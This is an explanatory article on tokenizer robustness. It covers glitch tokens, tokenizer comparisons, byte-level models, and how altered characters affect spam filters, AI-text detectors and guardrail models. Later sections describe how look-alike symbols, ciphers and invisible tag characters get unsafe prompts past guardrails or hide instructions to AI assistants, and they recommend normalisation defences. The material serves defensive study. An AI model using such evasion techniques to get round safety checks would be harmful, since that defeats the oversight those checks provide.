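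Researchers call under-trained tokens "glitch tokens" when they cause strange output. The best-known example is " SolidGoldMagikarp", which begins with a space. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) presents a method for finding under-trained tokens from a model's weights.

Many training programs shrink every number in the model slightly at each step, which is called weight decay. Training text keeps restoring the vectors of common tokens, but a token that never appears only shrinks. If each step multiplied its vector by 0.99999 (an invented figure), then after 500,000 steps its length would be

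0.99999^500,000 ≈ 0.007

of the original. A very short vector is therefore a warning sign.

This doesn't work for models that use the same table to read tokens and to predict them, because prediction adjusts every row at every step. Tokens that never come next all move in a similar direction, however. Land and Bartolo averaged the vectors of tokens known to be unused, called the average u, and computed each token's cosine distance from it:

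distance = 1 − (v · u) ÷ (|v| × |u|)

Here v is the token's vector, and a distance near 0 means that it points the same way as the unused ones.

They then checked the most suspicious 2% of each vocabulary with prompts designed to make the model repeat a string. If the model never gave the token a probability of at least 1%, they counted it as confirmed. For the open model OLMo v1.7, they also ran the prompts on almost the whole vocabulary and found 191 such tokens. The quick method had flagged 175 of them.

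Tokens confirmed to be poorly trained typically made up 0.1 to 1% of a vocabulary. GPT-NeoX-20B had only 10, while OLMo v1.7, which uses the same tokenizer, had well over 100. The difference probably comes from the training text, since GPT-NeoX's developers used one collection for both the tokenizer and the model. In Cohere's Command R models, Land and Bartolo found poorly trained tokens made from parts of the English flag emoji, including its invisible tag characters, and traced them to a program that converts Wikipedia pages.

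Researchers could test commercial models only by asking them to repeat text. OpenAI's models before GPT-4o failed on many tokens from their shared vocabulary, and GPT-4o, which has a new tokenizer, failed on others. Some suspicious strings caused errors in Claude 2.1, but none of them did in Claude 3.

Open models can provide clues about closed ones. OpenAI's open-weight *gpt-oss* models use a tokenizer that extends the one for GPT-4o and o4-mini, according to their model card. The post *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* used the published weights to argue that GPT-5 had trained on phrases from adult websites. A commenter objected that the length of a vector depends on many things, and that the argument works only if training used a particular kind of weight decay. Later detection methods rely less on such assumptions. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) describes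 one called GlitchMiner, which searches for the tokens that leave a model least certain about what comes next.

In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested every token of ten open-weight models in October 2026 and classed an average of 14.9% as glitch tokens. The share was 17.2% for Llama-3.1-8B, whereas Land and Bartolo had confirmed about 0.4% for Llama 3 8B. Most of that gap probably comes from how Tang and colleagues defined a glitch token. They counted a token if the model failed to repeat it, spell it or count its characters, and models often miscount the letters of familiar words.

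Their remedy is to give the model an alternative split. They first tried deleting the joins that produce glitch tokens, which fixed 36.8% of them in Llama but broke 9.7% of the normal tokens. Since there are far more normal tokens, the total rose:

17.2% × (1 − 0.368) + 82.8% × 0.097 ≈ 18.9%

In Qwen3.8-27B, removing the token "rastructure" also prevented the tokenizer from building "Infrastructure". To avoid this problem, Tang and colleagues left the tokenizer unchanged and replaced each glitch token after tokenization, using whichever split made the model pass the most tests. This fixed 85.1% of glitch tokens and broke no normal ones. Two of the three tests concern spelling and length, so some of the gain may come from making letters visible to the model rather than from avoiding badly trained vectors.

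The best level of splitting differed between models. When Tang and colleagues deleted joins one, two or three levels deep, Qwen did best at two levels and Llama at three. They also cite reports of glitch tokens in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, but they didn't test either model.

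## How tokenizer design and training change robustness

Splitting the same text into different tokens shows how well a model handles unfamiliar token sequences. It doesn't show whether training the model with another tokenizer would have made it more robust, because a model learns its token vectors for one vocabulary. Comparing released models doesn't show this either. Qwen3 and Llama 3 have different tokenizers, but they also differ in training text, architecture and length of training, any of which could explain a difference in robustness.

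Altıntaş and colleagues therefore trained fourteen models that differ only in their tokenizers. Each has about one billion parameters, not counting its table of token vectors, and trained for the same number of steps on the same mix of English, Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi. Their random starting values also match. The researchers made one large table covering every token in the fourteen vocabularies and gave each model the rows it needed, so a token shared by two models began with the same vector in both.

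### Results for the fourteen tokenizers

The test starts from 40 very easy questions, such as "The capital of France is", each with a short list of possible answers. Native speakers translated them into the other four languages and altered them in ways typical of each language. Some mathematics and science questions bring the total to 4,941 items. The table shows relative drops for half of the tokenizers. "Noise" covers typing errors, badly scanned letters, missing spaces and similar damage.

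| Tokenizer | Vocabulary size | Noise, English | Noise, other languages | Styled characters | Average, all categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TokenMonster | 32,000 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.51 | 0.17 |
| XGLM | 256,008 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| ByT5 | 259 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o | 200,000 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.24 |
| Qwen-3 | 151,646 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.26 |
| Llama-3.2 | 128,256 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.59 | 0.26 |
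| Tekken | 130,000 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| All fourteen | | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.53 | 0.24 |

Styled characters reduced accuracy the most, with a relative drop of 0.53. The models answered 95% of the ordinary English questions correctly on average, so a drop of that size leaves about 45%. Guessing among four answers would get 25%.

XGLM's drop was only 0.11 because its tokenizer applies NFKC, so the model received plain letters in place of most styled ones. This score alone doesn't prove that NFKC was responsible, since XGLM's tokenizer also differs from most of the others in its method (Unigram) and its large vocabulary. But Altıntaş and colleagues also tested changes that NFKC cannot undo, including upside-down letters and hyphens between letters, and on these XGLM had the largest average drop of all fourteen models, 0.53, compared with 0.45 overall. The Qwen-3 and Aya tokenizers apply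 only NFC, and their models did no better than most on styled letters.

Look-alike letters were much less harmful, with an average drop of 0.11 in English. Zero-width characters made no difference on average in Chinese but caused a drop of 0.24 in Farsi, where correct spelling depends on them.

Noise did not always cause a larger drop in other languages than in English, despite the gap between the two noise averages. Typing errors caused a drop of 0.18 in both English and Italian, 0.19 in Chinese, 0.24 in Turkish and 0.26 in Farsi. The worst result for noise, 0.53, came from Chinese written in Latin letters without spaces. The drop was 0.60 when such text kept its spaces, so the Latin letters probably caused most of it.

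Part of every drop probably comes from how the researchers chose the questions. They kept those that most of the models answered correctly in the original wording, so almost any change was more likely to lose right answers than to gain them. Even replacing an English question with an equivalent expression, without unusual characters or errors, produced a drop of 0.08. Compared with that, the losses from look-alikes and English noise are modest, but the loss from styled characters is still large.

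### What the comparison leaves mixed together

Different developers made the fourteen tokenizers for different purposes, so the tokenizers differ in vocabulary, algorithm, normalisation and training text at once. Altıntaş and colleagues can show that one tokenizer led to a more robust model than another, but usually not which feature was responsible. Isolating the effect of one feature would require new tokenizers that differ only in that feature.

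Compression did not explain the results. The researchers found no significant correlation between performance on the altered questions and tokens per word, the share of words that split, or how evenly each tokenizer treats the five languages. The mBERT tokenizer averaged 1.54 tokens per word and ByT5 averaged 5.79, but their models had similar drops in performance (0.24 and 0.22). This is further evidence that token density does not in itself cause errors.

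TokenMonster had the best average even though its vocabulary is small and comes only from English text. Many tokenizers have separate tokens for "hello", "Hello" and " hello" with a leading space. TokenMonster produces fewer of these variants, and it looks ahead before deciding on a split. Altıntaş and colleagues suggest that this consistency helps, but they call it speculation.

A small relative drop can also hide a weak start. The TokenMonster model answered 88% of the ordinary English questions and the Llama-3.2 model answered all of them. After English noise they would have had about

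0.88 × (1 − 0.10) ≈ 79% and 1.00 × (1 − 0.15) = 85%

so the "less robust" model still answered more of the damaged questions correctly. The same thing happened when the researchers applied a method that converts a model's token probabilities into probabilities for bytes. It cut the average drop of the Gemma-2 model from 0.26 to 0.17, but accuracy on the unaltered questions fell from 86% to 65%.

Chance in training also affects robustness. Three models with the Llama-3.2 tokenizer and different random starting values had average drops of 0.24, 0.26 and 0.27. Apart from TokenMonster, all the tokenizers fall between 0.22 and 0.27, so retraining the models could change most of their ranking. The researchers report that most of the differences they discuss are statistically significant, but their tests resample the questions and don't retrain the models.

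Another check suggests the same. All the models had trained on the same number of tokens, so those with more compact tokenizers had trained on more text. When the researchers trained four of the models on identical text instead, the average drop barely changed (0.24 compared with 0.25), but Comma was no longer the most robust of the four. The clear effects of tokenizer choice are XGLM's on styled characters and, with the reservation about its weak start, TokenMonster's on the average.

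### Does a larger model cope better?

Altıntaş and colleagues conclude that the tokenizer matters more for robustness than model size or the amount of training. They base this partly on three models with the Llama-3.2 tokenizer, which had average drops of 0.26 at both 300 million and 1 billion parameters and 0.22 at 7 billion. They also tested released models, including several sizes of Qwen3 that share a tokenizer.

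| Model | Noise, English | Styled characters | Average, all categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 tokenizer, 300M | 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.26 |
| Llama-3.2 tokenizer, 1B | 0.15 | 0.59 | 0.26 |
| Llama-3.2 tokenizer, 7B | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| Qwen-3 tokenizer, 1B | 0.16 | 0.57 | 0.26 |
| Released Qwen3-0.6B | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Released Qwen3-1.7B | 0.06 | 0.52 | 0.17 |
| Released Qwen3-4B | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
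| Released Qwen3-8B | −0.03 | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| Released Qwen3-14B | 0.04 | 0.37 | 0.13 |

The averages combine different trends. In the controlled comparison, English noise reduced the largest model's performance less than half as much as the smallest model's, while styled characters were equally damaging at every size. A larger model may learn more from the misspellings in its training text, but that text contains too few styled characters for a model of any size to learn to read them.

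The released Qwen3 models weaken the researchers' conclusion further. The 8-billion-parameter version had a drop of 0.30 on styled characters, about half that of the small model with the same tokenizer, and no drop from English noise. The tokenizer can't explain this improvement because both models use it. The effects of size and training are harder to separate, because Qwen3's developers trained the smaller versions partly to imitate larger ones. More training doesn't always reduce the drop. The released Llama-3.2-1B was trained for much longer than its counterpart in the study, but both had a drop of 0.59 on styled text.

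### Why commercial models seem to do better

Even the best of these results looks poor compared with paultendo's February 2026 test, in which GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly read a heavily altered contract. But most of his substitutes were modified Latin letters, and a contract gives far more context than a styled question of a few words. The commercial models are also probably much larger and trained on far more text.

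The scoring may account for some of the difference too. Altıntaş and colleagues didn't ask the models to write an answer. They calculated how probable each listed answer was as a continuation of the question, and divided by its length so that long answers were not at a disadvantage:

score = ln P(answer | question) ÷ number of bytes in the answer

The answer with the highest score counts as the model's choice. This method suits base models, but after a question in styled letters, a base model may predict more styled letters. The answers in most items were still in plain letters, so all of them could become improbable together. The invented probabilities below illustrate a possible result.

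| Question about France | Answer | Probability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Paris | 0.2 | −0.32 |
| Plain | London | 0.05 | −0.50 |
| Styled | Paris | 0.002 | −1.24 |
| Styled | London | 0.001 | −1.15 |

With the styled question, London gets the higher score and the item counts as wrong, although Paris is still twice as probable. This happens because dividing by length favours longer answers when every probability is very low. The published scores don't show how often this happened, but the researchers could find out by having the same models write their answers.

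A chatbot, by contrast, can restate the question in plain letters or reason about it before answering. Zheng and colleagues' experiment with split words is consistent with this, since base models imitated the apparent misspelling while tuned models replied in ordinary English. Tuning didn't help with styled text under the scoring used here. In all four pairs of base and tuned models from Llama and Gemma, the tuned model had a slightly to moderately larger drop, such as 0.63 compared with 0.53 for Llama-3.2-3B. If tuning helps a chatbot read such text, the benefit probably appears only when the model can write out a response.

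### Models that read bytes

In *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026) measured how much errors disrupt a token sequence by counting the tokens that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn the original sequence into the damaged one. Random character changes caused 4 to 10 times as many of these edits as dropping words at the same rate.

The comparison exaggerates what a single error does, because a rate of 10% means a tenth of the characters in one case and a tenth of the words in the other. In five-letter words, changing each letter with a probability of 10% damages

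1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

of the words, already four times as many. Still, the effect depends on the tokenizer. Across 18 language models, the responses varied by 2.0% when words were missing and by 4.8% when characters were wrong. Both figures are small, which fits the narrow range among most of the fourteen tokenizers.

A byte-level model avoids the problem because a wrong letter changes only one or a few bytes and leaves the rest of the sequence intact. In the study by Altıntaş and colleagues, ByT5 had the smallest drop on English spelling errors (0.04 for spelling and grammar combined), although it was trained on less text than any other model. It had no advantage on styled characters, where its drop was 0.53, because their bytes are as unfamiliar as their tokens.

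ByT5's drawback is longer sequences. It needs 4.40 tokens per English word, while the other thirteen tokenizers need between 1.14 and 1.75. The attention step compares each position with all the earlier ones, which takes about n²/2 comparisons for n positions, so a sequence four times as long needs about sixteen times as many.

Developers have looked for ways to keep the bytes but shorten the sequence. Bao, Leng and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Token-Trained Models into Byte-Level Models*, describe models that group bytes into chunks, either of a fixed size, or at spaces, or wherever the next byte is hard to predict. A design called H-Net learns the boundaries itself:

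1. A small network reads the bytes and produces a vector for each.
2. A router compares neighbouring vectors and places a boundary where they differ enough.
3. A large network, which does most of the work, processes one vector per chunk.
4. Another small network turns the results back into bytes.

In the version Bao and colleagues use, the probability of a boundary between two bytes is half the cosine distance between their vectors, the same measure Land and Bartolo used to find under-trained tokens. The router places a boundary when this probability is at least 0.5, which means the vectors are at right angles or further apart. Because the vocabulary isn't fixed, the boundaries can adapt to a misspelt word.

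Tests from 2025 and 2026 mostly favour this approach. *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (2025), which introduced H-Net, compared models trained on the same data with the same computing budget. None had trained on damaged text. On HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most sensible ending for a short passage, all the byte-level models were more robust than the token-based one, and an H-Net with two levels of chunks did best. *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model* (2026) also reports that a token-based Llama 3.2 declined sharply under minor character noise, and that both byte-level models did better.

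*H-Net++* (2025) tested robustness to corruption of an invisible character, the zero-width non-joiner. Its Persian model kept its accuracy above 50% when 40% of these characters were corrupted, while the token-based models failed badly when more than 20% were corrupted.

The gains in English can be small. In *Going Deeper With Memories* (2026), a new byte-level design averaged 29.00% over clean and damaged HellaSwag questions, compared with 27.73% for an ordinary transformer. Random guessing among the four endings would score 25%, so both models were weak. The changes to HellaSwag are also mild for a byte-level model. They drop, repeat or space out letters, or change capitals, using only ordinary keyboard characters, so they don't test look-alikes or styled letters.

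Altıntaş and colleagues tested such characters on two released models that group bytes into chunks, and found no general advantage. BLT-1B had a drop of 0.61 on styled text. Bolmo-1B had a drop of 0.23 on English noise, a larger drop than with any of the fourteen tokenizers, though it answered only 65% of the ordinary English questions correctly. These models differ in training as well as design, so they are weaker evidence about byte-level reading than the matched H-Net comparison. But a model that learns its chunk boundaries from ordinary text may place them badly in unusual text.

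Bao and colleagues build such models by converting token-based ones instead of training from scratch, which saves a great deal of computing. Their converted Llama-3.2-3B scored 51.8 on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, compared with 56.0 for the original. The conversion also trains the router to reproduce the old tokenizer's boundaries, so the new model may keep some of the old model's weaknesses.

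### Training on altered text

Developers can also keep the same tokenizer and train the model on damaged text. Tao and colleagues report that this improved accuracy under noise by up to 19% without reducing it on clean text. It is harder to determine whether such training gets the model used to unusual tokens or teaches it that different spellings can mean the same thing.

Srivastava and Chiang (2026), in *Different Perturbations, Different Mechanisms*, separated these possibilities in August 2026. They continued the training of Llama-2-7B on German, Italian and Arabic web text, with a different kind of alteration in each version of the experiment:

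- none, as a control for the extra training
- varied splits, in which the tokenizer randomly skips some of its joins and the letters stay the same
- random replacement of tokens by other tokens
- character noise, with at most one inserted, deleted, changed or swapped letter per affected word
- sound-based changes that imitate how dialects differ from the standard language

They adjusted the varied splits and sound-based changes to raise the number of tokens per word about as much as character noise did, so any difference in results should come from the type of change rather than token density.

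They froze each model and trained simple classifiers on its vectors, using only the standard language. They then tested the classifiers on dialects, for example on recognising a request in South Tyrolean German to set an alarm. The gains below are averages over nine combinations of language and task, calculated from the published scores, which mix accuracy with another measure, F1.

| Extra training | Average gain over the original model | Better than unaltered text |
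|---|---|---|
| Unaltered text | 2.8 points | |
| Varied splits | 2.2 points | in 2 of 9 |
| Replaced tokens | 2.8 points | in 4 of 9 |
| Character noise | 4.3 points | in 7 of 9 |
| Sound-based changes | 2.7 points | in 4 of 9 |

Srivastava and Chiang emphasise that models given extra training beat the original model in 43 of 45 comparisons, but most of the improvement came from ordinary training on unaltered text. Only character noise clearly added to that improvement, and it gave the best score in six of the nine combinations. In recognising German requests, training with character noise raised accuracy on dialects from 61.1% to 71.2%, compared with 65.4% for unaltered text and 63.3% for varied splits.

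Training on varied splits was therefore not enough, even though it made the text about as token-dense as character noise did. Training with character noise also brought the model's vectors for standard and dialect versions of a sentence closer together. In German, their average similarity rose from 0.78 to 0.90, compared with 0.82 after training on varied splits. This suggests that the model learned to treat different spellings alike.

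The extra training lasted only 2,500 steps and adjusted only a small set of added parameters. Varied splits might help more if a developer used them from the beginning. A smaller trial with Qwen2-7B was run only once. Character noise gave the best dialect score in four of six combinations, but the original model was still best at recognising names in both German and Arabic.

The noise also came from each language's own alphabet, so the model practised on misspelt words but not on a Cyrillic letter in a German word, a mathematical bold n or a zero-width space. A developer who wants a model to read such characters would probably have to include them in the training text, or normalise the input where that is safe.

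## Filters and detectors that read text differently from the model

Training can help a model read altered text, but it doesn't improve a separate check that runs before the model. If the model recovers a broken word and the check doesn't, the check's result no longer applies to the text the model acts on.

Checks that protect people have the same problem. A spam filter processes code points or tokens, while the person who opens the mail sees shapes. Let c(x) be a check's verdict on a text x, either "pass" or "block", and r(x) the meaning that the reader gets from it, whether the reader is a person or a model. A stressor s shows that the check is unreliable when

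r(s(x)) = r(x), but c(s(x)) ≠ c(x)

The reader must still be able to understand the text. Text that nobody can understand has lost its meaning, so a filter or detector may correctly classify it differently.

Unusual spelling or characters can make a filter allow harmful text or block harmless text, because the filter responds to the spelling instead of the meaning. Security researchers pay less attention to wrongful blocking, but it harms people who did nothing wrong, such as poor typists and people writing in Persian, which needs invisible characters.

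A better model can also make an unchanged check less effective. Suppose a check misses 20% of altered unsafe messages and the model understands half of those it receives. The model then receives and understands 10% of all the altered unsafe messages. If a new model understands every message it receives, that figure doubles to 20%.

### Why spelling changes a verdict

Keyword lists are the simplest case, since one changed or added code point in a word prevents a match.

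A classifier doesn't need an exact match, but it has learned which tokens tend to appear in unwanted text. Suppose a small spam classifier starts from a score of −2, adds 2 for "funding" and 1.5 for "loan", and ignores tokens it doesn't know. It converts the total into a probability of spam with the formula

P(spam) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−score))

and blocks anything above 50%. All the weights here are invented.

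| Message | Score | P(spam) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains "funding" and "loan" | −2 + 2 + 1.5 = 1.5 | 82% | block |
| The same, with "funding" broken into unknown tokens | −2 + 1.5 = −0.5 | 38% | pass |

The developer could retrain the classifier on spam that contains strange characters. If the retrained classifier adds 3 for any such character, the broken message scores 2.5 and is blocked again, although the classifier still doesn't recognize the word. But a harmless message with one strange character and no suspicious words now scores −2 + 3 = 1, a 73% probability of spam, so the classifier blocks that too.

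The most capable checks are guardrail models, which are language models fine-tuned to judge whether a text is safe. Like other language models, they can recover some broken words. However, a guardrail model is often much smaller than the model it protects, because it has to run on every message, and its training data may have included altered text mostly as examples of what to block.

### Fifteen guardrail models

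Bassani and Sanchez (2025), in *On Guardrail Models' Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*, measured both missed unsafe prompts and safe prompts wrongly flagged as unsafe. They tested 13 guardrail models and two versions of a general-purpose Mistral model set up for the same job, all dating from February 2025 or earlier. Each model judged 100 clearly unsafe prompts and 100 safe ones, first in plain English and then with various alterations.

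One alteration replaced letters in each prompt's keywords with similar-looking symbols. These symbols are cruder than the look-alike characters in earlier sections because a reader would notice them. The table gives averages calculated from the published rates.

| Models | Unsafe missed, plain | Unsafe missed, altered | Safe blocked, plain | Safe blocked, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian, IBM (4) | 1% | 0% | 2% | 94% |
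| Llama Guard, Meta and Nvidia (6) | 5% | 14% | 0% | 27% |
| Mistral-based (3) | 6% | 15% | 0% | 34% |
| Shield Gemma, Google (2) | 27% | 36% | 0% | 7% |
| All 15 | 7% | 13% | 1% | 43% |

The average share of unsafe prompts missed nearly doubled, but the share of safe prompts blocked rose far more. All 15 models blocked more safe prompts, at rates ranging from 3% to 99%.

The Granite Guardian models would look almost perfect in a test that used only unsafe prompts. To count both kinds of error, we can subtract the percentage of safe prompts that a check blocks from the percentage of unsafe prompts it blocks. A perfect check scores 100 points, and one that blocks at random scores 0. Granite Guardian's score fell from about 98 on plain text to 6 on altered text. Shield Gemma missed more unsafe prompts than any other check, but its score fell only from 73 to about 58.

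Bassani and Sanchez suggest that the Granite Guardian models had learned to treat disguised keywords as unsafe regardless of the prompt's content. With one ordinary typing error in each keyword, these models also blocked between 7% and 62% of safe prompts, depending on the model and the kind of error, while none of the other models blocked more than 3%.

A person who can try several alterations will get more prompts past the check than these averages suggest. The researchers disguised keywords in six ways and counted a prompt as missed if any of the six got through. By that measure, the models missed 42% of unsafe prompts on average, compared with 7% in plain text.

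When the researchers wrote whole prompts in one cipher, 11 of the 15 guardrail models allowed every prompt, safe or unsafe, and two others blocked every one. General-purpose models can often read simple ciphers, so a model might understand a request that its guardrail cannot.

Bassani and Sanchez tested only the checks. They note that most language models can understand prompts altered in these ways, but they didn't measure whether a model would have understood and answered the ones that got through. Another safeguard might have stopped some of them. The prompts were all in English, and there were only 100 of each kind. By the rule of thumb used earlier for the contract test, a check that misses none of 100 could still have a true miss rate of about 3%. The researchers also left out commercial services, although other studies have found similar gaps in them.

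### A detector of AI-written text

In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (October 2026), Creanga and Dinu tested a detector on text meant for human readers. The detector, based on RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, judged whether a machine had written an English text. It caught every machine-written sample in ordinary letters. When look-alike characters replaced 5% of the characters, or about 15 per text, 13% of the samples escaped detection. That share rose to 32% at 10% substitution and 41% at 20%, and was still 41% at 30%.

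A plausible explanation for the levelling off is that by 20%, look-alikes have already broken most of the longer words, so further swaps mostly hit words that are no longer familiar tokens. The swaps also seem to have either reversed the detector's score for a sample or barely changed it. The score runs from 0 (human) to 1 (machine). At 20% substitution, the average score was 0.59 and the detector still caught 59% of samples, a match that would occur if nearly every score was close to 0 or 1.

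Creanga and Dinu also tried a detector that compares the sequence of verbs in a text. With 30% of characters replaced, the program that extracts the verbs failed outright on only 5.2% of texts, but it often returned the wrong verbs without any warning. The researchers say that 70% of the verbs changed, because the similarity between the old and new sets was 0.30. This measure, called Jaccard similarity, divides the verbs that two sets share by all the verbs found in either. If each set has *n* verbs and they share *k*,

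*k* ÷ (2*n* − *k*) = 0.30, so *k* ≈ 0.46*n*

About 54% of the verbs had therefore changed, assuming the sets were the same size. The detector was of little use anyway, since it barely beat chance on the type of text it handled best.

The larger problem was that the RoBERTa detector, at its normal setting, labelled 76.3% of human-written academic abstracts as machine-written, even without unusual characters. Suppose a journal receives 1,000 abstracts, 100 of them written by machines. The detector catches 98.5% of machine text, so it would flag about 98 of those and 687 of the 900 human-written ones. Only about one in eight flagged abstracts would be machine-written.

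The researchers then raised the score needed to flag a text to 0.9999. This removed the false accusations, but the detector now caught only 1.2% of machine-written texts. They found no single setting that worked well. This seems inconsistent with the perfect score of 1.000 they reported for ranking academic abstracts. That score means machine-written abstracts practically always scored higher than human ones, so some setting should separate the two groups. The figures may come from different samples, and the 76.3% may reflect a badly chosen setting more than the detector's ability.

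The test used one detector and mostly text from Bloomz, an old model, so the escape rates don't apply to current products. It does compare two repairs cleanly. Applying NFKC left the escape rate at 41%, as expected for letters from another alphabet. Replacing common look-alikes with Latin letters cut it to 2%. The researchers wrote the replacement table for the kind of swap they had made, so it might miss other swaps more often.

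### Invisible characters in phishing mail

These laboratory tests don't show whether anybody uses such changes on a large scale, but *ASCII smuggling crosses over from AI prompt injection to phishing evasion* (Kochavi and Wolstencroft, 2026) provides evidence from real mail. Microsoft had built a search for invisible tag characters to find emails with hidden instructions to AI assistants. The search found a large amount of phishing mail that offered business loans and contained no hidden instructions. The senders had put single invisible characters inside words such as "funding" so that filters would not recognise the words.

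On 8 February 2026, the search matched about 21,000 messages, according to Microsoft. The next day it matched more than 1.3 million. The count peaked at 2.37 million on 26 February and dropped to almost nothing every weekend. By late March, weekday counts had fallen by about 80%, and the count fell sharply again after 15 May. About 96% of the matches came from senders with finance-themed domain names, and Microsoft counted 148 such domains on the first day.

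Microsoft's *Trend spotting email techniques* (2021) had already described attackers who broke up keywords with invisible characters in email bodies and subject lines. The 2026 campaign differed in its scale and in its use of tag characters, which had become well known through research on AI systems.

These figures count attempts, whether or not they worked. Microsoft reports that other layers of its protection flagged more than 99% of the messages without needing to detect the tag characters. Those layers check the sender's reputation, the links and many other features that breaking up a word doesn't change. The remainder could still be large, since 1% of the messages on the peak day is almost 24,000. Microsoft sells the product it describes, and nobody outside the company has checked the 99% figure.

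Most of the mail went out through ActiveCampaign, a legitimate email marketing service. The company told Microsoft that its moderation system gives messages with invisible characters the same verdict as the plain versions. Matching verdicts don't show that the system blocks these messages, because it could be letting both versions through.

Microsoft's filters can also turn a message into a picture and recover the text with optical character recognition, software that reads letters in images. The filter then works on what the recipient sees, so invisible characters inside words make no difference. Boucher and colleagues found that this approach sometimes misreads ordinary letters, but a few such errors matter less in a copy used only for filtering than in text to be translated. The approach doesn't protect an AI assistant from a hidden message, which is missing from the picture but still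 reaches the assistant if the original text goes to the model.

### Cleaning the text in the right order

Microsoft sums up its advice as "normalize before you match" and recommends the same treatment for mail that an AI assistant will read. A full procedure has several steps:

1. Count the tokens in the text as it arrived and compare the count with the text's length. Later steps remove the evidence: in the February 2026 contract test, replacing the look-alikes brought the token count back to normal.
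2. Normalise the text, so that equivalent characters have one form.
3. Look for look-alikes among the remaining characters, and map them to plain letters or flag them.
4. Remove or flag invisible characters that have no proper function where they stand.
5. Normalise again if anything has changed.
6. Give the result to both the check and the model.

To see what happens when the steps run in the wrong order, suppose a simple filter blocks any message containing the word "not", and someone writes the word with a mathematical bold n.

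| | Filter before normalisation | Normalisation before filter |
|---|---|---|
| Text that arrives | bold n, plain o and t | bold n, plain o and t |
| Next step | filter finds no "not" and passes the message | NFKC turns the word into plain "not" |
| Step after that | NFKC turns the word into plain "not" | filter finds "not" and blocks the message |
| Model receives | plain "not" | nothing |

Normalising text after the filter has checked it makes the failure worse, because it restores the forbidden word before the text reaches the model. Without normalisation, the model would have received an unfamiliar token that it might have misread.

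The order of normalisation and look-alike mapping also matters, because NFKC and the confusables data disagree on 31 characters, according to paultendo. If a program applies the confusables data first, "test" spelled with the old long s becomes "teft", and "account10" with a styled 1 and 0 becomes "accountlO", with the letters l and O at the end. If it applies NFKC first, both come out correctly. He also found that NFKC makes most of the confusables table unnecessary, and cut the table to 613 entries, less than a tenth of its original size.

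That shorter table is safe only in a system that applies NFKC first, and many don't. paultendo reports that the Chromium browser only splits accented characters into letter and accent before checking for look-alikes, the programming language Rust uses NFC, and the web framework Django does no normalisation. Two programs can therefore classify the same name differently even if they use the same list of look-alikes.

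The second round of normalisation is easy to forget. The Unicode Consortium warns that joining two normalised strings doesn't always give a normalised string. If one ends in a plain a and the next begins with a separate circumflex accent, the joined text needs another pass to produce the single character â. Deleting an invisible character between the letter and the accent has the same effect, and inserting a user's text into a longer prompt can too. But cutting a normalised text into pieces leaves every piece normalised.

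Developers sometimes clean only the copy of a text that goes to the check. When the text contains a hidden message, this is worse than no cleaning. Suppose a web page contains an ordinary paragraph and an invisible instruction. Cleaning removes the instruction, so the check receives only the paragraph and passes it. The model then receives the original page with the instruction still in it.

Giving the check and the model the same cleaned text removes differences in the characters they receive, but they may still disagree because their tokenizers and training may differ. Misspellings also remain, because no Unicode normalisation form corrects them.

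### What cleaning destroys

Every step can damage legitimate text. NFKC turns superscripts into ordinary digits, so "5 × 10²" (500) becomes "5 × 102" (510). It also splits ¼ into a 1, a slash and a 4, so "2¼ cups of flour" in a recipe looks like 21/4 cups, or 5.25.

The Unicode Consortium says that NFKC "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text" and compares it to converting text to capitals, which is sometimes useful but can remove information. It suggests NFKC for loose matching, where a program must recognise similar strings but need not preserve them. The XGLM tokenizer applies NFKC to all text, and its model handled styled letters well but could not distinguish superscripts from ordinary characters.

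A service could therefore send the model text in NFC, which keeps 10² intact, and run the check on both that text and an NFKC copy. The check then covers everything the model will receive, as well as a version with disguised characters converted to ordinary ones. Checking both versions also blocks more harmless messages. If the check wrongly blocks 2% of them in each version, and not always the same ones, it could block up to 4% in total.

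Removing all invisible characters turns some Persian words into others and breaks up some emoji, such as the face with spiral eyes, which separates into a face and a "dizzy" symbol. Flagging invisible characters also requires exceptions, because the first version of Microsoft's search flagged every tag character and kept matching harmless messages that contained the flags of England, Scotland or Wales. The Unicode Consortium's security standard defines limited contexts for joining characters in names and other identifiers. A cleaning program could use similar rules to keep a non-joiner between two Persian letters but remove one from the middle of an English word.

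Mapping look-alikes to Latin letters is the most destructive step for text in other alphabets. The Russian word сор ("litter") consists entirely of letters that resemble Latin ones, so a program that maps every look-alike turns it into the English word "cop". Longer Russian words usually become a mixture of Latin and Cyrillic letters, which is the same problem the mapping fixes in English. People can still read these words, but a search for the correct spelling no longer finds them.

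Mapping only words that mix alphabets avoids most of this damage. It leaves a Russian company's name in an English sentence unchanged, since all its letters are Cyrillic, and still repairs an English word with one Cyrillic letter. A short word made entirely of look-alikes remains ambiguous, so a program has to use the surrounding language to decide which word the writer meant.

### Comparing tokens with length

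Counting tokens doesn't change the text, so it avoids these drawbacks. Zychlinski and Kainan (2025), in *Broken-Token*, tested it as a way to recognise encoded prompts. They collected about 20,000 English prompts and encoded each in five ways, which gave about 120,000 prompts including the originals. They then looked for the number of characters per token that best separated the encoded prompts from the originals.

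In one example, a 613-character passage took 128 tokens with GPT-4o's tokenizer, or 4.8 characters per token. The encoded version was the same length but took 294 tokens, or 2.1 characters per token. The best cut-off for this tokenizer was 2.92 characters per token, and those for the Qwen 3, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 tokenizers were between 2.69 and 2.81. Accuracy ranged from 99.7% to 99.9%.

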